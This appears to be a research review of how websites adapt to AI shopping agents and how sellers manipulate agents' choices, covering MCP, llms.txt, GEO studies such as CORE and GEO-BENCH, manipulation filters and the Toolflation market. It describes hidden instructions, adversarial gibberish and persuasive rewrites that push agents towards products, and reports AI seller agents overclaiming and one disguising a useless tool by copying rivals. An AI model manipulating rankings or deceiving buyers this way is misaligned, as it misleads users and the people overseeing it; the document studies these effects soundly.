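Kulikowski and More recommend real button and link elements, labels tied to their form fields, and an "Add to cart" button that stays in the same place on every product page. They warn against transparent layers over controls and very small controls, since a vision model may discard anything under 8 square pixels. OpenAI's advice for ChatGPT, quoted in Search Engine Journal, is to add descriptive roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms. Accessibility specialists have asked for most of this for years, so a shop that already works well with a screen reader needs few further changes.

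### APIs, MCP and agent-to-agent protocols

With an API, the agent can get a list of chairs with adjustable armrests in one request, instead of finding and ticking a filter on the page and reading the results. This removes the risk of missed clicks and half-completed forms. However, each shop's API works differently, so a developer used to have to connect the agent to each one separately.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how agents connect to a website's tools. A shop runs an MCP server, which gives any agent a list of tools, such as "search products" and "add to basket", with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent's language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the software around the model makes the call and returns the result. MCP does not standardise what the result contains, so one shop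 can name a field "price" and another can name the same field "amount".

Two newer proposals build on the same idea. NLWeb, from Microsoft, gives each site a single address that accepts questions in ordinary language and returns answers in schema.org vocabulary. Every such address also works as an MCP server (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026, *Towards an Agent-First Web*). WebMCP, a proposed web standard, puts the tools inside the page open in the browser, so the site can ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, such as a purchase, in a dialog box.

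Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for cases where the shop also has an agent. The buyer agent might make a request that no fixed search tool covers, such as asking whether the shop can carry a chair up to a third-floor flat before Friday. The seller agent might need to check with a driver before it replies.

A much simpler option is llms.txt, a plain text file that briefly describes a website and links to its most important pages. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed it in 2024 so that a language model could find its way around a site without reading all of it. Sites use a different file, robots.txt, to list what crawlers may visit. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web, points out that llms.txt blocks nothing and that no crawler has to read it.

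### Proof that the user agreed to pay

Even with better labels, a shop that receives a $239 order from an agent does not know whether anyone authorised the purchase. If the cardholder later disputes the charge, the shop will need evidence of authorisation. Floridi and colleagues argue that a site would have to verify an agent's authority to use payment details, and that the bank would need to do its own check.

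Payment protocols for agents use digitally signed records to show what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, calls such a record a mandate. A user who is present signs the final basket, which includes the item, shop and price. A user who will be away can sign instructions in advance, such as "a chair with adjustable armrests, under $250, by Friday". Any later change to the record invalidates the signature, so the shop and the card company can compare the purchase with what the user approved. The signature proves that the user agreed to those terms, but a chair that meets them may still be uncomfortable.

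Commerce protocols cover more of the ordering process, including the basket, delivery options and confirmation. Google's guide describes one, the Universal Commerce Protocol, as an emerging standard that will let Google's search agents do more.

### The virtuous cycle

Floridi and colleagues expect these methods to spread largely by themselves, because better sites and wider use of agents encourage each other. They cite early adoption of llms.txt, including by Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, as evidence that this has begun.

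The argument holds only if adapted sites work noticeably better for agents and agents use what the site owners add. Researchers have tested both conditions.

### One shop, built twice

The most direct test of a whole site is in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026). They built two versions of a small online shop with the same products, prices, stock, ratings and checkout. The baseline version kept its product data inside JavaScript and labelled only some of its controls. The agent-ready version also published the data as JSON files and JSON-LD, labelled more controls, and attached product IDs and stock levels to its basket buttons. It added pages of supporting evidence, dates showing when information was valid, and clearer descriptions of what each product was for.

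Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, attempted five tasks using the same open-source browser software. Each model did each task ten times on each version, for 300 runs of up to thirty steps each. Two annotators marked every run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. In a partial success, the agent achieved the main objective but left a smaller problem, such as an incomplete answer.

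Agents passed 134 of 150 runs on the agent-ready site (89.3%) and 74 of 150 on the baseline (49.3%). They also needed fewer steps on the agent-ready site, averaging 6.49 compared with 9.31. The improvement varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Main difficulty | Baseline | Agent-ready | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking stock and using the basket | 73.3% | 96.7% | 23.4 points |
| 2 | Extracting all of a product's details | 23.3% | 100% | 76.7 points |
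| 3 | Comparing products | 16.7% | 93.3% | 76.6 points |
| 4 | Choosing under several constraints | 60.0% | 76.7% | 16.7 points |
| 5 | Finding a store policy | 73.3% | 80.0% | 6.7 points |

Tasks 2 and 3 account for 46 of the 60 additional passes. The differences on tasks 4 and 5 are small enough to be due to chance. Task 4 is the most like buying the office chair, because the agent has to satisfy several requirements at once. Even on the agent-ready site, nearly a quarter of task 4 runs fell short of a full pass. Elnaffar and Rashidi attribute some of the remaining errors to the agents' own reasoning, since the site presented the information clearly.

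The baseline also looks better if partial successes count. On that measure, agents completed 78% of runs on the ordinary site and 91.3% on the adapted one. The adapted site mainly helped agents give complete answers. Partial successes fell from 43 to 3, while outright failures fell from 33 to 13.

The experiment has serious limits, and Elnaffar and Rashidi acknowledge most of them by calling it a proof of concept. They used one prototype shop, which they built themselves. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so ten runs of one task by one model are closer to one repeated observation than to ten separate ones. The baseline may also be less readable than a typical shop, since many real shops already publish structured data for search engines.

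The bigger problem is that the agent-ready version combined many changes, some of which added information. An agent may have done better at comparing products because the data was in JSON, because the buttons had labels, or because the page now included what each product was for. This result alone therefore doesn't justify recommending JSON-LD. A shop owner whose site is as bare as the baseline could reasonably conclude that making all the changes together is worthwhile.

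### Separating format from information

*Affora* (Gao, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of format. It tested sixty interface components, such as menus, date pickers and sliders, changing the underlying code while keeping each task's content and goal the same. In one sequence of repairs, correcting the semantics, so that the code correctly identified each control, raised agents' success rate from 43% to 67%. Making the available choices and current state readable as well raised it to 90%.

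The second repair addresses faults that labels alone don't fix. A drop-down menu may have a good label but show its options only after a click. An "Added to basket" message may vanish after a few seconds, before the agent looks again. About half of the improvement came from fixing such faults, none of which involves facts about a product.

Agents succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML, but between 68.3% and 86.7% of the time with eight widely used component libraries, which developers use to avoid building menus from scratch. To a person, the task looked equivalent in each case. Visual style hardly mattered to agents that read the page's code. They completed 99.5% of tasks across sixteen visual themes, so a shop does not need to look plain to suit them.

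Gao tested his or her own design system. On interfaces built by others, it helped mainly where these faults were present, which is a reason not to expect a 47-point gain on a site that is already sound.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compares browsing a shop's pages with three other ways for agents to use the shop. The researchers set up four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks. One group of agents clicked through ordinary pages. Another searched an index made by crawling those pages in advance, a third connected to the shops through MCP, and a fourth connected through NLWeb. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses a correct product or includes a wrong one.

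Across four models, agents scored an average of 0.67 with ordinary pages and 0.75 to 0.77 with the alternatives. The results for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, favour the alternatives less clearly.

| GPT-5 | Ordinary pages | Crawled index | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a specific product (F1) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Meeting a vague request (F1) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
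| Finding the cheapest offer (F1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Using the basket and checkout (F1) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average cost per task | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.18 | $0.09 |
| Average time per task | 522 s | 114 s | 94 s | 59 s |

Direct connections worked best for well-defined tasks. For vague requests, such as a compact keyboard for working away from home, GPT-5 did better by browsing the shop than by using MCP or NLWeb. This may be because an agent often needs to see what a shop stocks before it can narrow down a vague request.

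The crawled index should interest website owners most, because it did as well as or better than the protocols on every type of task and only required shops to publish pages that a crawler could read. But real shops change their prices and sell out of products, so an index would need constant updating. The index also couldn't take orders, so Steiner and colleagues gave those agents ready-made functions for the basket and checkout. Readable pages may therefore be enough for search, but there is a good case for giving agents a direct connection when they need to buy.

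### Who reads llms.txt

By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that agents rarely read llms.txt files. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined server records for 137,210 domains that use analytics from Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools. About 28% of the domains published the file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026.

Most requests for the few llms.txt files that were fetched came from something other than AI agents. SEO audit tools made 21.7% of the requests, and tools or researchers studying llms.txt made another 12%. AI agents and the services that support them made 10.5%, and the bots that fetch pages for AI search products made 1.1%. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file from a site that didn't have one, which suggests that agents don't look for the file unless a link or an instruction points them to it.

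*Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence up to October 2026. It cites a test in which fifteen tools each visited a documentation page three times, and none of the 45 visits included an automatic request for llms.txt. The testers had given the tools the page's exact address, so the tools had little reason to look for other files. Qian and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found no outside study that separated the effect of llms.txt from that of ordinary page retrieval.

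Estimates of how many sites publish one range from under 0.005% of all websites to Linehan's 28%. The 28% is for Ahrefs customers, who are more interested in SEO than most site owners, and Linehan treats it as an upper bound. Qian and colleagues cite two other surveys, of popular or commercially selected sites, that found rates of around 8% to 10%.

Google states in its search guide that Search does not use llms.txt, but within days its Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse, a tool for testing websites. John Mueller of Google then explained that the file is not meant for search and called it a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read technical documentation. Linehan's records are consistent with this explanation, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was among the most frequent AI visitors. The file may therefore be useful to a software company, but probably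 not to a chair shop.

Roughly 38,000 of the domains in Linehan's sample had adapted to agents, but almost no agents responded, which does not fit well with the virtuous cycle. Linehan attributes the spread of the file to speculation that AI companies would start to read it, and website builders such as Wix now generate it automatically. The number of sites that adopt a method is therefore weak evidence of whether it works.

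### Protocols and shops in late 2026

MCP has the strongest evidence of wide use. Floridi and colleagues, drawing on sources from 2025, report that the software kits for building with it are downloaded more than 8 million times a week. But developers use MCP to connect agents to many kinds of systems, including private databases and code editors, and automated builds may download the same kit many times. The figure therefore shows that MCP matters to developers, but it doesn't measure how many shops accept orders through it.

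Actual purchases are a better measure. In Forter's Black Friday data, agents placed few orders, and only one in five of those went through a commerce protocol. WebMCP was still a proposal, though Chrome let sites test it with real visitors through an origin trial.

Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is "Agent-Ready" By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents could build a checkout but could not answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, can provide a working checkout to all its merchants at once, but it cannot write their cancellation policies for them. In the office chair example, the agent would be able to order the chair without knowing whether it would arrive by Friday.

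The available measures of readiness would not detect this. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* explains that the tool reports how many checks a site passes but gives no score out of 100, because the standards are still emerging. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, examined the tool's output and found six checks, only two of which are weighted: one for the accessibility tree and one for how much the layout shifts as the page loads. The checks for llms.txt and WebMCP have no weight. Weighting only labels and stable layout is consistent with Gao's results, but a page can pass both checks without including any delivery information.

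### Whether better agents will need the help

Most of these experiments used models from 2025, and better ones have since been released. If agents learn to use any page that a person can, much of the work of adapting websites for them may be needed only temporarily.

In Elnaffar and Rashidi's experiment, the model with the lowest pass rate on the baseline site gained the most from the agent-ready one, and the model with the highest gained the least. GPT-4.1 rose from 32% to 86%, and Grok 4 Fast from 64% to 94%. In the tests by Steiner and colleagues, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the score for vague requests on ordinary pages from 0.49 to 0.78, and no change of interface helped GPT-4.1 nearly as much. But a stronger model is not always better at operating a website. GPT-4.1 completed every basket and checkout task through ordinary pages, while GPT-5 scored only 0.64.

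*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with five models on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. Access to the sites' own APIs helped every model. GPT-5's score rose 13.4 points, from 36.5% to 49.9%, about as much as the score of GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model. The study also tested tools written by another language model, which packaged sequences of clicks into a single command. These reliably helped only agents weaker than the model that wrote them.

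In the same study, GPT-5 reached 52.9% without any added tools, slightly more than with the APIs, when it ran on different software that showed it screenshots as well as the page's code. The comparison is rough because the two software packages differ in other ways too, but it suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of website APIs by improving how their agents browse.

Cost is a more durable reason to adapt. Even where GPT-5 was as accurate on ordinary pages as with the protocols, it took several times as long and cost more. *webMCP* (2025), a proposal for page metadata that appears to be separate from Chrome's WebMCP, cut token use by 67.6% in its authors' own tests, with almost no loss of quality. But these savings go to whoever pays for the model, while the shop pays for the changes to its site. The shop benefits only if cheaper visits lead to more orders, which is for now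 the weakest part of the virtuous cycle, because agents place so few orders that most shops would struggle to notice a gain.

Greater capability also doesn't help when information is missing. If a shop hasn't published the armrest specification or a delivery date, even a very good agent can only look elsewhere, ask the shop or buy from a competitor. The agent also can't establish by reasoning that the user agreed to spend $239, so the shop will still want a record of that consent, however well the agent can use its checkout page.

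## How do sellers get agents to choose them?

A chair maker can make its chair easy to compare by listing the price, armrests and delivery date, but the agent may still buy a different one. The maker can then cut the price, build a better chair or rewrite the listing, and rewriting costs very little. Studies of how much rewriting helps have found effects ranging from almost none to first place four times out of five.

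### Why a seller's words can change the choice

When an agent compares eight chairs, its language model receives one text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the eight listings. Developers train models to follow the instructions and the request and to treat the listings as information, but nothing in the text enforces that division. If the training fails, the model may follow a sentence in a listing as an instruction instead of treating it as evidence about the chair. The model also can't test the chairs, so most of its information about them comes from the sellers.

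Software tools offer the cleanest test of how descriptions affect agents' choices, because researchers can make two tools identical in every other way. Agents choose MCP tools by reading their descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did exactly the same job and edited one description in each pair. When they added a sentence saying that the tool was the best and should have priority, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, used it more than seven times as often as the unedited one. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times. Some edits worked on only one of the two models. GPT-4.1 used a tool 9% to 44% more when its description linked it to a famous company or person, while Qwen used it at most 6% more.

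Tests with identical tools exaggerate the effect of wording, because any difference can break a tie. When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%, so Faghih and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. But wording can also outweigh a real difference between tools. According to *Advertising to Agents* (2026), praise placed next to a numeric limit in ordinary prose drew agents towards tools that could not do the job.

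### From missing facts to hidden instructions

A seller's mildest option is to supply what the agent is looking for. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) lists what a shop's product team can change: missing attributes, structured data, words in the title, reviews, price and delivery. Its software compares a shop's products with the rivals that AI assistants recommend, then proposes the change most strongly correlated with the gap. This correlation is weak guidance, because a famous brand may have both fuller listings and more recommendations without one causing the other. When Ghose Chowdhury deliberately degraded one attribute at a time, the software identified the degraded attribute in 39 of 100 trials.

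A seller can also change the wording without adding any facts about the chair, for example by putting a summary at the top or adopting a more confident tone. Less scrupulous sellers invent test results or customer reviews. In the most extreme cases, the seller adds text unrelated to the chair, such as an instruction to the model that is hidden from human visitors, or a string of apparent gibberish that a program has found to push the model towards a particular product.

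### The early results

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They rewrote web pages in several styles and measured how prominent each page became in a model's answer. The methods raised visibility by up to 40%, and citations, quotations and statistics were among the most effective additions. However, a model can devote half of its answer to one chair and then recommend another, so greater prominence doesn't necessarily mean that a seller's product will be chosen.

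In the seller part of the ACES study, Allouah and colleagues measured purchases instead. For each product category, they had a buyer agent shop 200 times, shuffling the positions of the eight products. They picked one product at random from those that had sold. A second model, acting for the seller, received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales. It rewrote the product's description once, having been told not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buyer agent then shopped another 200 times with the same sequence of positions, so any systematic change in sales must have come from the new description.

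The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Across eight product categories and three buyers, the change was not statistically significant in 18 of 24 cases. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 points for a toothpaste to 23.6 points for a phone cover, both with Gemini. A seller can't know beforehand whether a rewrite will help, but it is inexpensive enough to be worth trying. A real shop would probably do somewhat worse, since it rarely knows its rivals' exact sales and those rivals can rewrite their listings too.

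Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains in *C-SEO Bench*. They tested most of the 2023 styles and two new ones on about 16,000 documents in six areas: shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. They measured how early the model cited each document. Only three of 54 combinations of method and area showed a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most successful method, inspired by llms.txt, added a summary for the model at the top of the document. It moved shop products up by an average of 0.36 places. Putting a product first in the list the model read moved it up by 2.77 places, which suggests that ordinary SEO still matters more than rewriting.

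Adding statistics, one of the methods a 2023 paper recommended, moved documents down by 0.80 places in debates and 0.53 in web questions. Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's main measure, the share of the answer's words devoted to a source. They point out that that paper's results look much weaker when the measure takes position into account.

They also increased the number of competing documents that used the same method, from one to all ten. The average gain shrank steadily towards zero, because a document can only move up a ranking if another moves down. If every chair maker adds a summary, each has paid for the work and none has moved ahead, though buyers may benefit if the summaries are informative. *Toolflation* (2026) found that this kind of competition can happen without human marketers, as AI agents told only to compete began rewriting their listings.

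### An 80% success rate

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger effects for a method called CORE. It starts with ten products from an Amazon search and tries to promote the last one. A language model drafts text, which the software appends to that product's listing. The model under test then ranks all ten products. If the ranking is too far from the desired one, another model call revises the draft, and the loop repeats until the ranking is close enough or the attempts run out.

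The added text is either a reasoned comparison that favours the product or a story that resembles a customer's review. Across 15 product categories and four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3), the more effective of the two put the product in first place in 80.3% of trials. Without the added text, the last product never came first. A third version of CORE, which appends gibberish computed with the help of a small model, succeeded only about a third of the time.

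### Fifteen methods on one scale

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods under the same conditions, but not CORE. It used 729 targets, mostly products, from five collections. Each target appeared in a list of seven to ten items, and the method could change only the target's description. The researchers shuffled each list ten times and took the target's median rank.

Their main measure is normalised rank gain (NRG):

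$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L - 1}$$

Here *r* is the target's rank, where 1 is best, and *L* is the number of items in the list. If a rewrite moves a chair from seventh to fourth place among ten, the gain is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 1), or 0.33. A move from last to first scores 1, no movement scores 0, and a drop in rank gives a negative score. Dividing by *L* − 1 makes short and long lists comparable.

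The results below are for the main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What the seller needs | Average NRG | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed gibberish (3 methods) | The model's internal weights | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0% to 10% |
| Persuasive text, written once | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% |
| Persuasive text, revised using the model's rankings | The ability to query the model | 0.179 | 24% |
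| Six strongest rewriting styles | Nothing | 0.079 to 0.125 | 9% to 22% |
| Four other rewriting styles | Nothing | −0.01 to 0.02 | 1% to 4% |

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) had the best average, 0.179, which amounts to about 1.6 places in a list of ten. This search method tried an average of 37 texts per target and kept those that ranked best. The strongest rewriting style, which combines several others, came second without querying the model. The difference between the two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

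The sellers with the most access to the model did worst. A program with a model's weights can calculate a string of gibberish that would raise a product's rank, but it does so for one exact set of instructions. When Nimase and colleagues ranked the products using different instructions, as a real platform probably would, the gibberish lost most of its effect, while persuasive prose remained much more effective.

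### Why the measured gains differ so much

The best method in Nimase and colleagues' comparison moved 24% of targets to first place, compared with 80.3% for CORE. Part of the gap comes from the choice of target. CORE always promotes the last product in a list, and the models largely followed the list's order, so every target has the most room to rise. Nimase and colleagues used every product as a target, including the 9% that already ranked first, and their shuffling removed most of the disadvantage of being listed last.

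CORE also revises its text using rankings from the same model that later judges it. TAP was the only method in the other study with that advantage, and it gained the most. Jin and colleagues also tested TAP and found that it never matched CORE's two prose versions, but the comparison was uneven. They developed TAP's text on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on other models, whereas they normally revised CORE's prose using feedback from the model under test.

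The scoring software can affect results as much as the method being tested does. Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts from StealthRank, one of the gibberish methods, first with that method's original script and then with their own. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and on one collection it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The original script used a prompt format meant for an older Llama model, listed the products and worded the request differently, and did not take the median over ten orderings. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which mattered most. A percentage from any one of these studies is not a reliable forecast of a shop's sales.

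Another reason for caution is that three of the four language models that did the ranking are small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth is GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest of the four to influence, with no method gaining more than 0.099, but newer evidence doesn't support a simple rule that better models are harder to persuade.

### Current models and live pages

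Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published real web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand offered six versions of one product, one with the original text and five with rewrites of it. All six had the same specifications and were priced within 0.2% of the brand's base price. ChatGPT running GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok then opened the pages and ranked the versions.

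CORE's version came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance, so CORE can influence newer models' rankings too. Three of CORE's inventors helped to write the study, and they gave CORE extra rounds of tuning on ChatGPT's rankings. But CORE did nearly as well on Gemini and Grok, whose rankings were not used for tuning.

CORE's lead depended heavily on the agent and on how the links were presented. When ChatGPT received one link to the brand's page instead of six product links, CORE's share of first places fell to 46.3%. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% in two fixed orders. CORE's page was last in one of those orders and first in the other, so a simple position effect can't explain both low figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which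 received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually ranked CORE's version last and chose the unedited original most often. A listing tuned for one company's agent may therefore rank lower with another's.

The high percentages also depend on the products being the same. When specifications match and prices are almost equal, an agent has little except wording to base its choice on. These experiments don't show how often better wording could get an agent to choose a product with a real disadvantage, such as a chair with fixed armrests.

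### What a filter catches

A marketplace could try to detect manipulative listings before an agent reads them. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 6% of untouched descriptions. They also tried detecting manipulation with a list of 78 promotional words and phrases. To calculate the gain from edits that escaped detection, they replaced every flagged edit with the original text.

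| Method | Edits the model flagged | NRG before filtering | NRG after the model's filter | NRG after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed gibberish (StealthRank) | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TAP, text by Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, text by Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Several styles combined | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
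| Summary for the model | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The filter easily caught gibberish but rarely caught confident prose. In the authoritative, summary and combined styles, most of the edits it flagged had failed to promote the product, so over 90% of the successful promotions got through. The word list, by contrast, flagged 74% of the texts in the combined style, which is why so little of that style's gain survives both filters.

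Using both filters raises the rate of false alarms to 10%. Even at 6%, a marketplace with a million honest listings would wrongly flag 60,000 of them. The rate is also hard to control. A threshold set on four of the collections to give 5% false alarms flagged 43% of the untouched descriptions in the fifth, which had only 30 products. None of the 15 methods was designed to fool the filter, as a determined seller's would be. A stronger model than the one tested, Qwen2.5-14B, might do better, as might newer defences that check a seller's claims against the product.

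### Where legitimate optimisation ends

Researchers have defined what a filter should catch in several ways. SEO practitioners distinguish "white-hat" methods from "black-hat" ones, and Puerto and colleagues regard white-hat rewriting as ethical because it changes only documents that the seller owns. Added statistics are a hard case for that rule. Kong and colleagues note that the usual instruction for adding statistics permits hypothetical data. One resulting description advertised an 18% improvement in heat retention that the product's specifications did not support, which a buyer would reasonably call a lie even though the seller owned the page.

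A rule that the facts about the product must support every claim handles that case better. Kong and colleagues applied a narrow version by checking the numbers in each description against the specifications. Their checker flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics but only one of CORE's. It didn't cover the customer reviews on each page, which all five methods had also rewritten. Rewriting a customer's review to win a ranking is deceptive even if every number in it is right, so the rule must also require that words presented as a customer's are the customer's own.

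Sellers can also easily make their text less accurate by accident. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) tested a method that takes competitors into account when choosing edits. A language model's rating of the text's faithfulness fell from 8.29 to 4.90 with this method, compared with 7.99 when the text was only made more concise.

But even a strict rule of accuracy doesn't prevent all manipulation. A hidden instruction to pick a certain chair contains nothing false, because it makes no claim about the chair. Sellers can also frame a true fact favourably. Saying that 9 out of 10 buyers kept a product is as accurate as saying that 1 out of 10 returned it, but Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o prefers the first wording.

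The question that Nimase and colleagues put to their filter suggests a rule that sellers may inform the buyer but not try to influence the ranking. This would forbid the hidden instruction, but it could also forbid useful work. A shop that adds the armrests to its structured data wants both to inform the agent and to be chosen by it, and so does a shop that writes an accurate summary for a language model. A rule against both practices would forbid most agentic AI optimisation.

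It seems better to judge the text by what it contributes than by why the seller wrote it. The test is whether it would be a good reason to choose the chair if the buyer could see it and knew the facts. The armrests pass this test, but the hidden instruction and the invented review fail. Confident praise is harder to judge. Advertising law in many countries tolerates vague praise, partly because people know not to take it seriously. That reason is weaker for agents, since *Advertising to Agents* found that they gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. Some models do discount vague praise, though. In Buecheler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave a vague claim of popularity far less weight than a specific one.

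Applying this test requires evidence about what buyers end up with, which a rank gain doesn't provide. A chair that rises from seventh to fourth scores 0.33 whether the new text revealed a real advantage or invented one. *SafeGEO* (2026) addresses this gap by using 600 shopping queries to examine whether sellers' rewriting leads agents to make harmful recommendations.

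## What happens when agents act for both buyers and sellers?

If a chair maker's agent writes the listing and the buyer's agent reads it, the purchase may be based on text that no person has seen. Floridi and colleagues call this "double-exclusion". In SEO, a shop owner still chooses whether to pay for a sponsored result or hire a writer, and a shopper still sees the results.

Floridi and colleagues expect misleading content to do more harm when agents read it instead of people because, in their view, agents lack a human reader's critical judgement. An agent's reasons are also hard to inspect, which makes manipulation hard to detect, and agents work so fast that bad practices could spread before anyone steps in. But they also name forces that could limit the damage. Users may prefer agents that explain their recommendations, industry bodies may agree on norms, and users may be able to challenge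 or override an agent's choice.

Researchers have since built markets with agents on both sides. Their results support the warning in some markets and contradict it in others, and they depend heavily on which model the sellers use.

### A market of real data tools

The closest test is *Toolflation* (October 2026), in which Tang and colleagues let agents compete to sell real software tools to other agents. The title compares the result to monetary inflation, because competing sellers add claims to their tool descriptions and each claim is worth less as the number grows.

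The tools came from the Apify store, which sells programs that collect data from websites. The researchers took ten that advertise Amazon data and ten that advertise Instagram data. For each platform, they chose 30 products or accounts and 12 fields, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. Each combination made one question, giving 360 per platform. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

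The tools varied widely. On Amazon, the best answered 92% of the questions and the next best 83%, while four, including a database of sellers' contact details, answered none. A buyer choosing a tool at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram, compared with 98% and 94% for a buyer who always chose a suitable one.

The buyer was either Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, or Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. It received one question and ten tool descriptions in random order, and had to pick a tool from these alone. Each tool had its own seller agent, which saw the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of its output. The seller also saw all the current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. Its instructed objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and it could rewrite its description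 or keep it. The instructions included nothing about honesty or exaggeration.

Five models played the sellers, one per market. There were 20 markets, one for every combination of seller model, platform (two) and buyer agent (two). Each began with the vendors' own descriptions, which the sellers then had nineteen chances to rewrite. The buyers made 166,320 choices, including those in some repeat runs.

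### Counting the claims

The researchers used another language model to list which of the 12 fields each description said the tool would return. Call that set *K*. Let *E* be the fields in the output record that the seller had seen, and *D* the fields that the tool actually returned for at least half of the 30 products or accounts. The study counts three things for each description:

$$\text{claimed} = |K|, \qquad \text{unsupported} = |K \setminus E|, \qquad \text{overclaimed} = |K \setminus D|$$

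The backslash means "except those in", so an unsupported claim is one that names a field missing from the seller's own evidence. The number of unsupported claims is meant to measure honesty, while the number of overclaimed fields measures accuracy. A seller whose sample record includes a star rating can claim ratings in good faith, even if the tool finds them for only ten of 30 products. That claim is supported but overclaimed. The honesty measure is imperfect because a field missing from the sample record might appear in others, but the accuracy measure covers that case.

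Sellers' descriptions contained more claims, and more false claims, in all 20 markets. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions overclaimed 0.4 fields on average. By the last five rounds, the average was 0.9 to 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as sellers, and 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of the fields claimed in a Gemini description were missing from the record the seller had seen.

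The database of seller contacts shows how this happened. No buyer chose it under its original description. In one market, its Gemini seller first added keywords about market research, which won no customers. By the fourth round it was presenting the database as a product scraper, and by the sixth it had copied the real product scrapers' opening sentence and list of fields. Buyers then chose the database up to 53 times a round, although it could not answer a single question. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied its rivals again. With the same buyer, the other four seller models ended the run describing the database as a source of seller contacts and won no selections.

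### What happened to the buyers and the best tool

The table gives averages over the last five rounds. Success is the percentage of questions the chosen tool could answer, listed first for Claude Code and then Codex. The best tool's share is the percentage of all choices that went to it, averaged over the two buyers.

| Descriptions written by | Amazon: success | Amazon: best tool's share | Instagram: success | Instagram: best tool's share |
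|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 87–88 / 89 | 63 | 74 / 80 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92 / 91 | 70 | 92 / 78 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 / 83 | 49 | 89 / 92 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94 / 89 | 47 | 93 / 90 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90 / 87 | 21 | 75 / 75 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 / 29 | 11 | 40 / 40 | 16 |

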